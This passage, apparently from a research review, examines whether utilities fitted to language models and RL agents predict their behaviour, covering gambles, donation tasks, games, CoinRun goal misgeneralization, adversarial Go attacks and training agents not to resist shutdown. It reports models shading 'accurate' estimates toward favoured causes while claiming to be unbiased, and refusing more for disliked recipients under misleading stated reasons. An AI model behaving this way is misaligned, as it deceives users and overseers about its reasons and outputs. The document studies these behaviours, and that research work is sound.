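An α below 1 means that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. A λ above 1 means that losses count more than equal gains. This is called loss aversion, and estimates of λ for humans are around 2. The function w adjusts the weight given to each probability, usually giving small ones more weight. If w(p) equals p, the formula becomes expected utility with gains and losses as the outcomes. Prospect theory has more parameters to adjust, so it can fit past choices better without predicting new ones better.

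*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) tested nine models on coin flips with gains and losses from £0.20 to £12. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble 94.3% to 99.9% of the time when it had a higher expected value than the sure option, and 0.2% to 10.0% of the time when it had a lower one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less consistent, at 83.5% and 10.8%. Llama 4 Maverick usually declined the gamble in both cases, taking it 31.9% and 22.8% of the time. When the expected values were equal, most models preferred the sure option.

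Prospect theory gave the best fit for eight of the nine models because it could capture this preference and other departures from expected value. Loss aversion was weak, with λ between 0.88 and 1.59. Every gamble had even odds, so the comparison provides little evidence about how models weight probabilities. An expected utility model can also include prospect theory's other features, diminishing sensitivity and extra weight on losses, so the result is better evidence against simple utility curves than against expected utility.

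The same models also rated how each outcome would feel, and these ratings followed a very different curve. When Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano rated gains and losses one at a time, the exponent was only about 0.16 to 0.20. With an exponent of 0.2, a coin flip for £10 or nothing would be worth 31 pence. When the two models rated many outcomes together, the exponent was 0.87 to 0.98. Their ratings did not reliably predict their choices better than the amounts of money did. A utility function fitted to a model's ratings of how outcomes would feel may therefore be of little use for predicting how the model will gamble.

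Earlier work gives prospect theory mixed support. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found that the theory described larger models better than smaller ones. The theory could not reliably summarize the choices of Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 14B, and the estimates of loss aversion were unstable. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that the effects of describing outcomes as gains or losses depended on the scenario. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which compares reasoning and conversational models, treats its prospect theory estimates as a compact summary of behavior rather than an explanation of how models choose.

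For many recent models, expected value alone predicts most choices between simple numeric gambles. Prospect theory improves predictions more for models whose choices depart from expected value, but neither theory predicts how the parameters will change with a new scenario or a different way of asking.

### When wrong beliefs spoil good choices

In the gambles so far, the prompt usually gave the probabilities, but an agent outside the laboratory has to estimate them. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success, then either declined or attempted the task, earning $1 for correct code and losing $1 for incorrect code. The researchers chose tasks so that the true chance of success averaged 50%. A model that accepted every contract would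 therefore earn nothing on average, while one that knew which tasks it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

They looked for the stated chance of success above which each model accepted a contract, allowing the threshold to depend on its profits so far. These thresholds matched nearly all the decisions. At the threshold p, a model with profits w should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

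p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w)

Suppose the threshold is 60% when profits are zero. If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −1.5, which means that losing a dollar matters one and a half times as much as gaining one. Repeating the calculation at other profit levels gives the whole utility function. By this measure, all the models were risk-averse.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the choices were approximately rational given the models' own estimates. The thresholds support this, but the fitted utility functions add less than they seem to. The equation can be rewritten as

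u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − p) / p) × (u(w) − u(w − 1))

so any threshold between 0% and 100% makes utility rise with profit. The method would have produced an increasing utility function whatever the models did. The researchers also chose the thresholds to fit the same decisions they then scored, and the models wrote their estimate and decision in one short answer, which may have made the two agree. The prompt told the models to maximize profit and to decline contracts if they weren't confident, so some of the risk aversion may have come from the instructions.

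The models' main problem was overconfidence. With a threshold of 60%, a model that estimates an 80% chance of success on every task accepts every contract and makes no profit on average. GPT-4.1 remained overconfident after repeated failures, and its profits stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only somewhat, but because it was risk-averse, this cut its acceptance rate to about half, and its profits rose. To predict whether an agent will attempt a task, a researcher needs to know its estimate of its own abilities as well as its values.

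*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) also separated beliefs from decisions, in less artificial tasks. Six models and 100 people steered a simulated drone through wind, judged how urgently patients needed care, and divided money among investments. They rated the danger in each situation, and the researchers measured how cautiously they acted at each level of perceived danger. In most cases, a model made similar decisions when it perceived similar danger, though Grok 4 did so less often.

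Five of the six models kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the most cautious in the medical and investment tasks but the least cautious with the drone. Even allowing for the choice of which model to leave out after seeing the results, the chance of such close agreement among five models would be below 1 in 2,000 if the rankings were random. This suggests that some attitudes to risk carry over between tasks, but a prediction of how Grok 4 would fly a drone based only on its medical decisions would have been badly wrong.

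## Do fitted utilities predict what language models do in other tasks?

Most tests so far use a model's choices to predict more choices of the same kind. People who worry about a model's preferences usually worry that they will affect its other work, for example that it will write a weaker report for a client it dislikes or give up early on a task whose result it doesn't care about. In 2026 several groups measured models' preferences and then looked for their effects in tasks where nobody asks the model what it prefers.

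### Writing for a preferred cause

The most controlled of these tests is in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, by Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman. They began with the 28 accurate fits described earlier, which covered seven models and four domains. Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, postmortems (reports on the causes of a technical failure) and Chinese-to-English translations. The prompts described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the model's text won.

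For every comparison, the model did the same task twice, once when promised an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once when promised one from the bottom third. Three other language models then judged which text was better, reading each pair in both orders and without seeing the promised outcomes. They picked a winner in 3,865 of 8,400 pairs and called the rest ties. Among the pairs with a winner, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time on average (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), compared with the 50% expected by chance.

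None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred outcome, but this is only weak evidence that there is no advantage. Each combination had only about 138 decided pairs, and after correcting for 28 tests, the preferred outcome would have needed to win about 64% of them to show a reliable advantage. The overall average is much more informative.

The result holds for the ordinary preference for saving more lives as well as for odd preferences, such as valuing one nationality above another. In the religion domain, every model's three favorite outcomes involved saving 1,000 people, and its three least favorite involved saving one. Yet the models did not write noticeably better to save 1,000 people than to save one.

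### What the comparison conditions rule out

Preferred outcomes might have made no difference because the tasks left no room for better work, because the judges couldn't recognize it, or because the models ignored the sentence about the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman tested these explanations with three more comparisons, using the same tasks and judging procedure. The table gives the share of decided pairs won by the text named first.

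| Comparison | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Postmortems | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred | 51.2% | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Appeal for effort against none | 76.8% | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" | 61.2% | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

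In the effort comparison, both prompts promised funding for care at a children's hospital, and one also urged the model to do its very best. The urging improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could write better and the judges could detect the improvement. The advantage was 26.8 percentage points over chance. For preferred outcomes, the top of the interval is an advantage of 3.6 points, less than a seventh as large.

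The appeal for effort made postmortems 66 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome added about two words. The judges tended to favor longer texts, so their judgments of quality may partly reflect length.

Developers had probably trained the models to oppose the harmful causes. After Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals, the remaining texts were still worse than those written with no cause at stake, so the sponsor did affect what the models wrote.

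This result also complicates the conclusion that elicited preferences have no effect on the quality of a model's work. Nobody fitted utilities to the harmful causes, but if the models would rank them far below everything else in the study, a fitted utility function would correctly predict worse writing at that extreme.

The main data contain weak evidence of the same effect. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps in utility, the preferred side won 57.3% of the time. That excess came from the policy domain, where five of the seven models ranked a national abortion ban last. It seemed to reflect worse writing for disliked policies rather than better writing for favored ones. Across all pairs, however, a larger gap did not reliably raise the preferred side's chance of winning.

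### Donation advice, refusals and accuracy

Some other behavior follows measured preferences closely. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models at the UK AI Security Institute. Each model compared every pair of 72 possible donation recipients and also ranked 36 of them directly. The direct rankings and those from the pairwise comparisons had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

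In separate conversations, a simulated user who had won the lottery asked which of two recipients to give the money to. The models' advice correlated with their earlier rankings at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among the recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

These correlations are less impressive than they look because the questions were so similar. To measure preferences, the researchers asked which recipient had the most positive impact on the world, which is also what a donor would want to know. When they asked the model to divide the money, they told it to give more to the "more useful" recipients. A model could answer all these questions from its beliefs about effectiveness, whether or not it cared which recipient got the money.

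For the advice experiment, Slama and colleagues used prompting techniques that discourage refusals. Without those techniques, all five models refused more often when the user asked about less-preferred recipients (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). Three models also gave different reasons for refusing, calling the donation a personal decision in 51% to 61% of refusals about the least-preferred quarter of recipients, but in 96% to 99% of refusals about the most-preferred quarter. A user could not tell that a refusal was related to the model's ranking. The ranking may not cause the refusals, though, since controversial recipients could both rank low and trigger trained caution.

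The researchers then tested whether the models' preferences among recipients affected their accuracy. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages from a benchmark called BoolQ, for a user who promised to donate a $1,000 prize to a named recipient if the answer was correct. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was less accurate for them, and two showed no reliable relationship.

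For the model with the strongest correlation between preference and accuracy (0.64), accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least-preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most-preferred. The preference ranking predicts which recipients get slightly better work, but it is almost useless for predicting whether a particular answer will be right.

Slama and colleagues found no significant effects in longer tasks, where the models used tools over many steps. They ran 53 research problems from the GAIA benchmark and 16 hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark for each model's five most-preferred and five least-preferred recipients. The test could have detected only fairly large effects, not one as small as the effect on BoolQ. For a model that solves 80% of the tasks, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups of recipients would be about 3 percentage points for GAIA and 5.5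 for Cybench, even if every run were independent. They also note that they did not directly measure sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

### Persistence, estimates and random picks

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found clearer effects in tasks that gave models other ways to favor an outcome. In an exploratory experiment, they asked three models to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error. They counted how many times each model tried before giving up. In separate prompts, the models rated how much they would like each recipient to get a donation.

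The correlation between liking and persistence was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With fewer than 20 recipients, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, so only Claude's result is clearly reliable. The experiment also left out refusals, which GPT-5.5 gave in most or all of its runs for American political parties and campaigns.

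In another experiment, a user asked models for the most accurate possible estimate of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that an estimate above a threshold would send a donation to a good cause, and an estimate below it would send one to a bad cause. In other versions, the two causes were swapped. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side of the threshold helped the good cause. Claude models often revised their estimates until the numbers fell on the side that helped the good cause, while stating in their reasoning that they were being unbiased.

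Betley and colleagues also asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activity they had rated higher in a separate conversation. These experiments used simple ratings or assumed values rather than fitted utility functions, and Betley and colleagues don't claim that a model pursues the same values in other contexts. But the results show that some preferences affect answers even when the user asks for accuracy or randomness.

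### Why a preferred outcome might not improve the work

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that pairwise choices don't reveal desires that motivate a model. This would explain why models write better when someone asks them to but not when more lives are at stake. It doesn't easily explain why Claude tried harder to send money to recipients it liked.

Slama and colleagues suggest two specific explanations for the weak effects on accuracy they found. Models may have learned associations that produce consistent rankings but have little influence on anything else. Or training for helpfulness may override preferences when a user needs help, as could reinforcement learning that rewards good answers regardless of their purpose. If the second explanation is right, preferences should have more effect in models with less of this training, or in situations where it is unclear what would be helpful.

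Alternatively, the models may assign a low probability to the promises being kept. It is hard to believe that a sponsor will save 1,000 people from terminal illness because an essay won a competition. If a model assigns a 1% probability to the promise being kept, every difference in expected utility shrinks to a hundredth of its size.

Against this, the harmful causes did affect the writing in similar prompts, and the models' reasoning rarely showed suspicion. The first point is only partly convincing, because a model trained to avoid harmful projects might write worse whenever a prompt mentions one, whether or not it expects the project to happen. A better test would keep the outcome the same and vary how credible the promise is.

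The models might also have been doing their best already. In its simplest form, this is unlikely for the writing tasks, because an appeal for effort produced texts that easily beat those from the ordinary children's hospital prompt. Texts written for preferred outcomes won only 48.6% of the time against texts from that ordinary prompt.

However, appeals for effort did not raise scores on standard exam-style benchmarks of science, mathematics and coding, so models may have no extra effort to give when a preferred outcome is at stake. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, models solved 57.7% with a preferred outcome at stake, 59.5% with a dispreferred one and 57.3% with none. Models may also have no extra effort to give on the BoolQ and agentic tasks.

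There is a subtler version of this explanation, in which a perfect maximizer works equally hard for outcomes it values very differently. Suppose extra care raises the chance of winning from 50% to 60%. Let u be how much better the promised outcome is than what happens if someone else wins, and let c be the cost of taking care, in the same units. Extra care is worthwhile if

0.1 × u > c

The left side is 0.2 for an outcome with u = 2 and 0.05 for one with u = 0.5. If c is 0.1, the maximizer takes care only for the better outcome. If c is 0, it takes care for both. For a harmful outcome with u = −3, care lowers expected utility even when c is 0.

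A system with no aversion to effort would therefore write equally well for one life and for 1,000, and worse for a harmful cause, as the models did. But the appeal for effort helped, which doesn't fit, because such a system would already have been doing its best for the children's hospital. The explanation works only if the appeal also changed the models' idea of what the judges wanted, for example by suggesting longer texts. Pairwise fits can't settle this, because they measure differences between outcomes, not which outcomes the model considers better than nothing or how averse it is to effort.

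Finally, fitted utilities may predict what a model does only when it is choosing between options. A model that keeps retrying a payment chooses each time whether to try again or give up. A model also chooses whether to answer a request or decline it, and whether to put an estimate above or below a nearby threshold. But the quality of an essay depends on hundreds of word choices, none of which is presented to the model as a choice between outcomes.

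This explanation fits more of the evidence than the others, but not all of it. Models wrote worse for harmful causes, and two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred. The studies also used different models, and Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced ones. A direct test would fit utilities to one set of models and attach the same outcomes to both kinds of behavior, such as which of two tasks a model does first and how well it does each.

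### Preferences inferred from games

The same problem appears when the task is a game with several things at stake. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) fitted one set of preferences to questionnaires and another to games, and compared the two. It tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

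Each model played one to five rounds with a scripted partner whose rule it knew, and both players received 10 tokens per round. In the public goods game, players could contribute tokens, which lowered their own earnings but raised the pair's total. In the collective-risk game, they risked losing tokens if their combined contributions were too small. In the common-pool game, they drew on a shared stock that could collapse. Every action also changed an environmental score that earned nobody any tokens.

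Apart from a fixed scale, the utility function was

U = θₘ × [(1 − θₐ)·X + θₐ·Y] − θₑ × |X − Y| + θᵥ × E

X is the model's earnings, Y is the partner's and E is the environmental score. The weight θₘ measures concern for money, and θₐ is the share of that concern that goes to the partner. A positive θₑ means the model dislikes inequality, and θᵥ measures concern for the environment. The absolute values of θₘ, θₑ and θᵥ add up to 1.

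Abels and colleagues estimated these weights together with five kinds of imperfection: noisy choices, discounting later rounds, sometimes looking only one step ahead, repeating (or avoiding) the previous action, and occasionally acting at random. Estimating both matters because a model that contributes little could be selfish or could be failing to account for later rounds. When they assumed nearly perfect planning and fitted only the preferences, they predicted held-out choices less accurately. They acknowledge that the data don't fully separate preferences from mistakes, which is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

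The questionnaires consisted of 15 choice tasks, many of them standard in economics and psychology, such as dividing money with another person. In these tasks, all three models weighted the other person's payoff about as much as their own (θₐ near 0.5) and gave a high weight to the environment. In the games, θₐ was close to zero and the environmental weight was much lower.

A difference of this size can reverse a prediction. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and gives 0.8 to the partner. In a single round where only earnings matter, the value of contributing one token is proportional to

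(1 − θₐ) × (−0.4) + θₐ × 0.8 = 1.2·θₐ − 0.4

This is 0.2 when θₐ is 0.5, so the model should contribute everything, and −0.4 when θₐ is 0, so the model should contribute nothing.

The researchers used the utilities fitted to the questionnaire answers to predict the final round of each game. In every game, every model's own payoffs were higher than predicted. Limited planning can't explain the gap, because the final round has no later rounds to plan for.

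Parameters fitted to one game helped predict the models' behavior in others. Abels and colleagues gave the models 23 personas with different priorities, such as caring only about the environment. They then used all the parameters fitted to one game, unchanged, to predict behavior in another. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as those of a benchmark that used the persona's intended priorities and assumed perfect play. Still, models with the purely environmental persona had an average environmental weight of 0.985 in the collective-risk game and only 0.423 in the common-pool game.

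The fitted utilities may have predicted behavior across games because all three games have tokens, rounds and numerical rules, which could lead a model without a persona to treat its own earnings as a score to maximize. When asked about sharing money, the model may instead treat generosity as the right answer. If so, the two utility functions describe how the model handles two kinds of task, and neither is its "true" preference. The study used only one wording for each game, so it can't show how much the results depend on presentation.

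### General principles and particular cases

In *Alignment Revisited* (2025), Gu, Wang and Han study a related gap, between the principles a model endorses and its choices in specific situations. Their prompts cover subjects such as morality, risk, fairness and reciprocity, and vary the context of the decision. One prompt presents a gamble about people with a deadly disease to check whether the framing affects the choice. Abels and colleagues cite the paper among studies in which models' choices vary with how the task is presented.

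A mismatch between a principle and a choice doesn't always count against a utility function. A model that endorses equal shares might give more to someone who is ill, because the illness changes what is at stake. But if a model accepts a treatment when told that one patient in three will survive and rejects it when told that two in three will die, it has ranked the same outcome in two ways. Comparing stated principles with actual choices is most informative when only the description of the outcomes changes.

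### Values in deployed conversations

Outside experiments, researchers can look for stable preferences in what models write to real users. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) identified 3,307 values in conversations with Claude 3 and 3.5 models. Some, such as transparency, appeared across many contexts, while others depended on the situation.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* grouped these into 339 broader values and looked for them in 309,815 conversations about subjective questions. The sample drew equally on three Claude models and 20 languages. For each conversation, a Claude model marked every value as present or absent. The researchers then adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, and looked for values that tended to appear together. They summarized the results in four scales:

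- deference to the user or caution about risks
- warmth or rigor
- depth or brevity
- candor about uncertainty or a focus on getting the task done

Opus 4.7 was the most cautious of the three models, and Sonnet 4.6 was the most deferential and the warmest. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigor in English and Russian. Anthropic suggests that two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might get different impressions of how good it is.

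The differences between models are small compared with the variation between conversations. On the scale from deference to caution, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are 0.38 standard deviations apart. If positions on the scale follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation will be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time. The four scales together account for only 15% of the variation that remains after the adjustments.

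The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out that Claude Sonnet 4.6, which assigned the labels, belongs to the same family as the models it described. Anthropic checked the labels by hand and on 800 translated conversations, but could not rule out some remaining bias between languages.

Data like these can show whether a model's typical behavior shifts between versions or languages, including in situations that experimenters wouldn't think to test. But they can't establish whether a single utility function explains the behavior, because a conversation log contains the model's answer but not the alternatives it rejected or the probabilities it assigned to their consequences. A model with fixed preferences about users' wellbeing might be warmer in Hindi because it expects Hindi speakers to respond better to warmth. Two models with different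 preferences might also write equally warm replies.

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's fitted utilities were similar across seven languages. This is consistent with Anthropic's results, because a model could rank outcomes the same way in every language and still speak to people differently in each. To find out whether language affects decisions as well as tone, researchers would need to give a model the same decision, with the same stated consequences, in each language.

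## Agents trained by reinforcement learning in unfamiliar situations

Researchers can test transfer more strictly with reinforcement learning agents in simple games than through conversations with language models. They know exactly which behavior earned reward, can build situations that never arose in training, and can observe the outcomes an agent produces instead of asking what it prefers.

### Goal misgeneralization in CoinRun

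An agent in an unfamiliar situation may act incompetently, or it may competently pursue a goal other than the one its developers meant the reward to teach. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) called the second failure goal misgeneralization and gave the first experimental demonstrations of it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Langosco and colleagues ran their best-known experiment in CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 when it reaches a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

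A utility function that values coins and one that values reaching the right-hand end predict the same behavior in every training level, so more levels of the same kind could not have distinguished them. Placing the coin at random makes their predictions differ. When this was done in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the tests, and it did so more often still with more randomization.

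Two wrong goals, reaching the wall at the end of the level and moving right, also fit the agent's original behavior. To distinguish between them, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 tests in which the agent reached the wall, it continued through, so it was moving right rather than heading for the wall.

The agent had an actor, which chose its actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to its estimates. Anyone who read those estimates as the agent's utilities would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

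Agents can also learn to value a means of getting reward as if it were the goal itself. In another game, an agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. It was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

### Is it an agent or a device?

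Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test that separates a wrong goal from incompetence. It compares two explanations of the path that a system takes. Under the agent explanation, the system is pursuing some goal R, and the researcher averages over a list of possible goals. Under the device explanation, the system follows some rule d with no goal behind it, and the researcher averages over possible rules:

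p(path | agent) = Σ p(path | R) × prior(R)

p(path | device) = Σ p(path | d) × prior(d)

A system is misgeneralizing its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment but the agent explanation gives its paths a higher probability. Langosco and colleagues applied this test to four kinds of path in a small grid, where every accessible square was a possible goal. A lower number in the middle columns means a better explanation.

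| Behavior | −log p, agent | −log p, device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal, as in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck when it starts somewhere new | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test classifies all four correctly. Like maximum entropy goal-directedness, it depends on the researcher's list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments. Langosco and colleagues didn't apply the test to the CoinRun agent. The more informal evidence that the agent had a goal is that it kept dodging obstacles on its way to the wrong place.

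### Preferences that training never constrained

CoinRun shows that an agent can pursue an unintended goal, but not whether a utility function generally fits the agent's choices in new situations. Brown and Young (2026) tested this with many agents and many pairs of objects in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*.

Brown and Young's agents saw images of random mazes on an 8-by-8 grid and had up to 200 steps to reach a goal object. Reaching it earned a reward of 1, and each step that didn't reach it earned a reward of -0.1. The goal was a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring, in black, red or blue, for 12 possible objects. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one goal each, and 96 more on one goal followed by another. They later added agents whose training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned nothing, bringing the total to 298.

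For the tests, Brown and Young added a new color, green, and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They tested each agent on every pair in 100 mazes and recorded which object it reached first, if either. For an agent that had only ever collected red crosses, nothing in the training reward favored a blue ring over a green diamond. It could have wandered about, or preferred one object in some pairs and not in others.

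Brown and Young fitted a score to each of 24 objects with the Elo formula from chess, which is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. A gap of 100 points means that the agent reaches the higher-scoring object first 64% of the time. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the 276 pairs of objects and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached first more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs, and the predicted probabilities were off by about 9 percentage points on average. The 24 scores therefore summarize most of an agent's behavior across the pairs.

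The accuracy figure excludes pairs in which the two objects' rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. As with language models, these close pairs would be the hardest to predict. The objects in each held-out pair had also appeared in other pairs, so the test shows that the scores work for new combinations of familiar objects but doesn't show whether they work for new objects. The experiment contained no gambles, so the scores describe which object an agent tends to reach, but not whether it would give up a sure second choice for an even chance of its favorite.

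### How earlier goals persist

The scores also depended systematically on each agent's training history. Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a feature, such as redness, by averaging the agent's scores over all the objects with that feature.

On average, shape influenced the agents' choices more than color did. After training on a red cross, an agent preferred crosses of other colors to other red objects. But an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least influence of any training feature, probably because the walls were also black.

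Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favoring color over shape. Both groups used mazes and the same training algorithm, so we can't predict what a new agent will do from a general rule about shape and color. Its choice depends on the particular shapes and colors, and perhaps on how clearly they show up in the image.

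Agents kept goals from the first stage of training after completing the second. An agent that learned to find blue diamonds and then red crosses still valued blue objects and diamonds, though neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. Agents trained on more features also pursued more kinds of objects.

When the two goals shared a feature, learning the first interfered with learning the second. If an agent learned to find red diamonds and then red crosses, its preference for red grew stronger, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. When the goals shared no feature, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of training order.

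### Predicting preferences from training history

All of these patterns come from watching trained agents. Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its list of training goals alone, with a method they call latent policy gradients. Instead of simulating a network with 4.8 million parameters, it simulates ten numbers, as many as there are colors and shapes in the tests:

1. Give each object a value that is the sum of the values of its color and its shape. These come from the ten numbers, through a table of weights that controls how fast the agent learns each feature and how far learning about one feature affects another.
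2. Convert values into choice probabilities with a softmax rule, giving "neither object" a value of zero.
3. Adjust the ten numbers in small steps to raise the chance of reaching the first training goal, plus a bonus for randomness. Without a distractor, this settles when the goal's value reaches 1/τ, where τ is the weight on the bonus.
4. Continue from there with the second goal, if there is one.

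The method uses the same 57 adjustable settings for all 298 agents. The fitted τ of 0.698 raises a goal's value to about 1.43, and the simulated agent then reaches the goal about 81% of the time.

The third step explains why an old goal can block a new one. Learning stops when the goal as a whole is valuable enough, and it makes no difference which feature supplies the value. With Brown and Young's fitted weights, and all values starting at zero for simplicity, the method gives these results:

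| Training | Value of red | Value of crosses | Value of diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The values of red and cross add up to 1.43 in both rows. In the second row, red had already gained much of its value from the diamonds, so training on crosses had little left to add. Given a choice between a blue cross and a red diamond, the method predicts that the agent trained only on red crosses will pick the cross 62% of the time, while the other agent will pick the diamond 80% of the time. Their predicted preferences differ even though their most recent goal was the same. Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals, which learn little about a new signal when an old one already predicts the food.

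Brown and Young compared the method with simpler ones. The loss in this table measures how far the predicted frequencies are from the observed ones, and is zero when they match exactly.

| Prediction based on | Loss |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 |
| The last training goal only | 0.204 |
| All training goals, ignoring their order | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
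| Scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

Knowing the training history closed nearly 80% of the gap in loss between guessing and using scores fitted to the agent's own choices. Most of the improvement over using the last goal alone came from knowing the earlier goal, and very little came from knowing the order. Hardly any of the accuracy came from overfitting, since the loss was 0.153 for agents left out of the fit. Settings fitted only to agents with one goal also predicted the choices of agents with two, with a loss of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing.

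The method picked the more popular object in 87.7% of pairs. When Brown and Young excluded the runs in which an agent reached neither object, the figure fell to 79.0%. The second figure better measures how well the method predicts preferences between objects.

The experiments used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each agent and no more than two goals in a row. Adding up a value for each feature works for objects made from a color and a shape, but it would not capture a goal such as "red things, unless they are round." The tests were also only mildly unfamiliar, since the mazes looked the same as before and only the objects changed.

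### Strong Go programs in rare positions

The agents in these mazes kept their skills but pursued unexpected goals. Programs that play the board game Go have failed in the opposite way. KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human, so we can predict how nearly all its ordinary games end by assuming that it chooses moves in order to win. But Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to exploit KataGo, and that opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023).

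The opponent played Go poorly. It let KataGo form a ring around a small group of the opponent's stones, and then it surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't defend the ring until it was too late, and it lost the game because the opponent captured those stones. Other strong Go programs had the same weakness, and a human expert could learn the strategy and win without a computer's help.

KataGo's moves in these games could mean that it had some goal other than winning, or that it was trying to win and made mistakes. Giving it more thinking time helps to tell which, as with the chess program that loses every game. When KataGo searched more positions before each move, the attack succeeded less often, although it still worked. We'd expect this from a player that is trying to win but misjudges a certain kind of position.

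Attempts to fix the weakness have had limited success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses: training on hand-built examples of such positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which found other versions of the ring trick.

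The Go program KataGo plays close to optimally on average, but it can still play badly in positions that rarely come up, because they have little effect on the average. An opponent that looks for such a position can create it in almost every game. A utility model fitted to ordinary games would correctly represent KataGo's goal as winning but wrongly predict that it would beat this opponent.

### Agents trained to have gaps in their preferences

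Developers can also deliberately train an agent to depart from expected utility theory. Elliott Thornley, who argued that capable systems need not have complete preferences, has proposed training agents to have no preference about how long they run before shutdown. He hopes that such an agent would not give up anything to delay or cause shutdown.

Thornley and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, trained simple agents to move around small grids, where they could collect coins and press a button that made the run longer. The reward depended on how many coins an agent collected relative to the most it could have collected in a run of that length, and it shrank when the agent kept choosing the same length over a series of runs. The reward was designed so that an agent does best by choosing between short and long runs at random and collecting as many coins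 as it can in either case. The trained agents came close to doing this.

An agent that follows the rule perfectly has a preferential gap, like the person torn between the egg and the album. It is equally likely to choose a short run with one coin or a long run with one coin, and adding two coins to the long run doesn't change those probabilities. But when both runs are long, it reliably chooses the one with three coins over the one with one.

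A researcher who had never compared two long runs might record equal utilities and miss the gap. A Bradley–Terry model fit to all the choices would probably score the long run with three coins above the short run, and would then wrongly predict that the agent prefers long runs.

### Whether trained systems pursue reward

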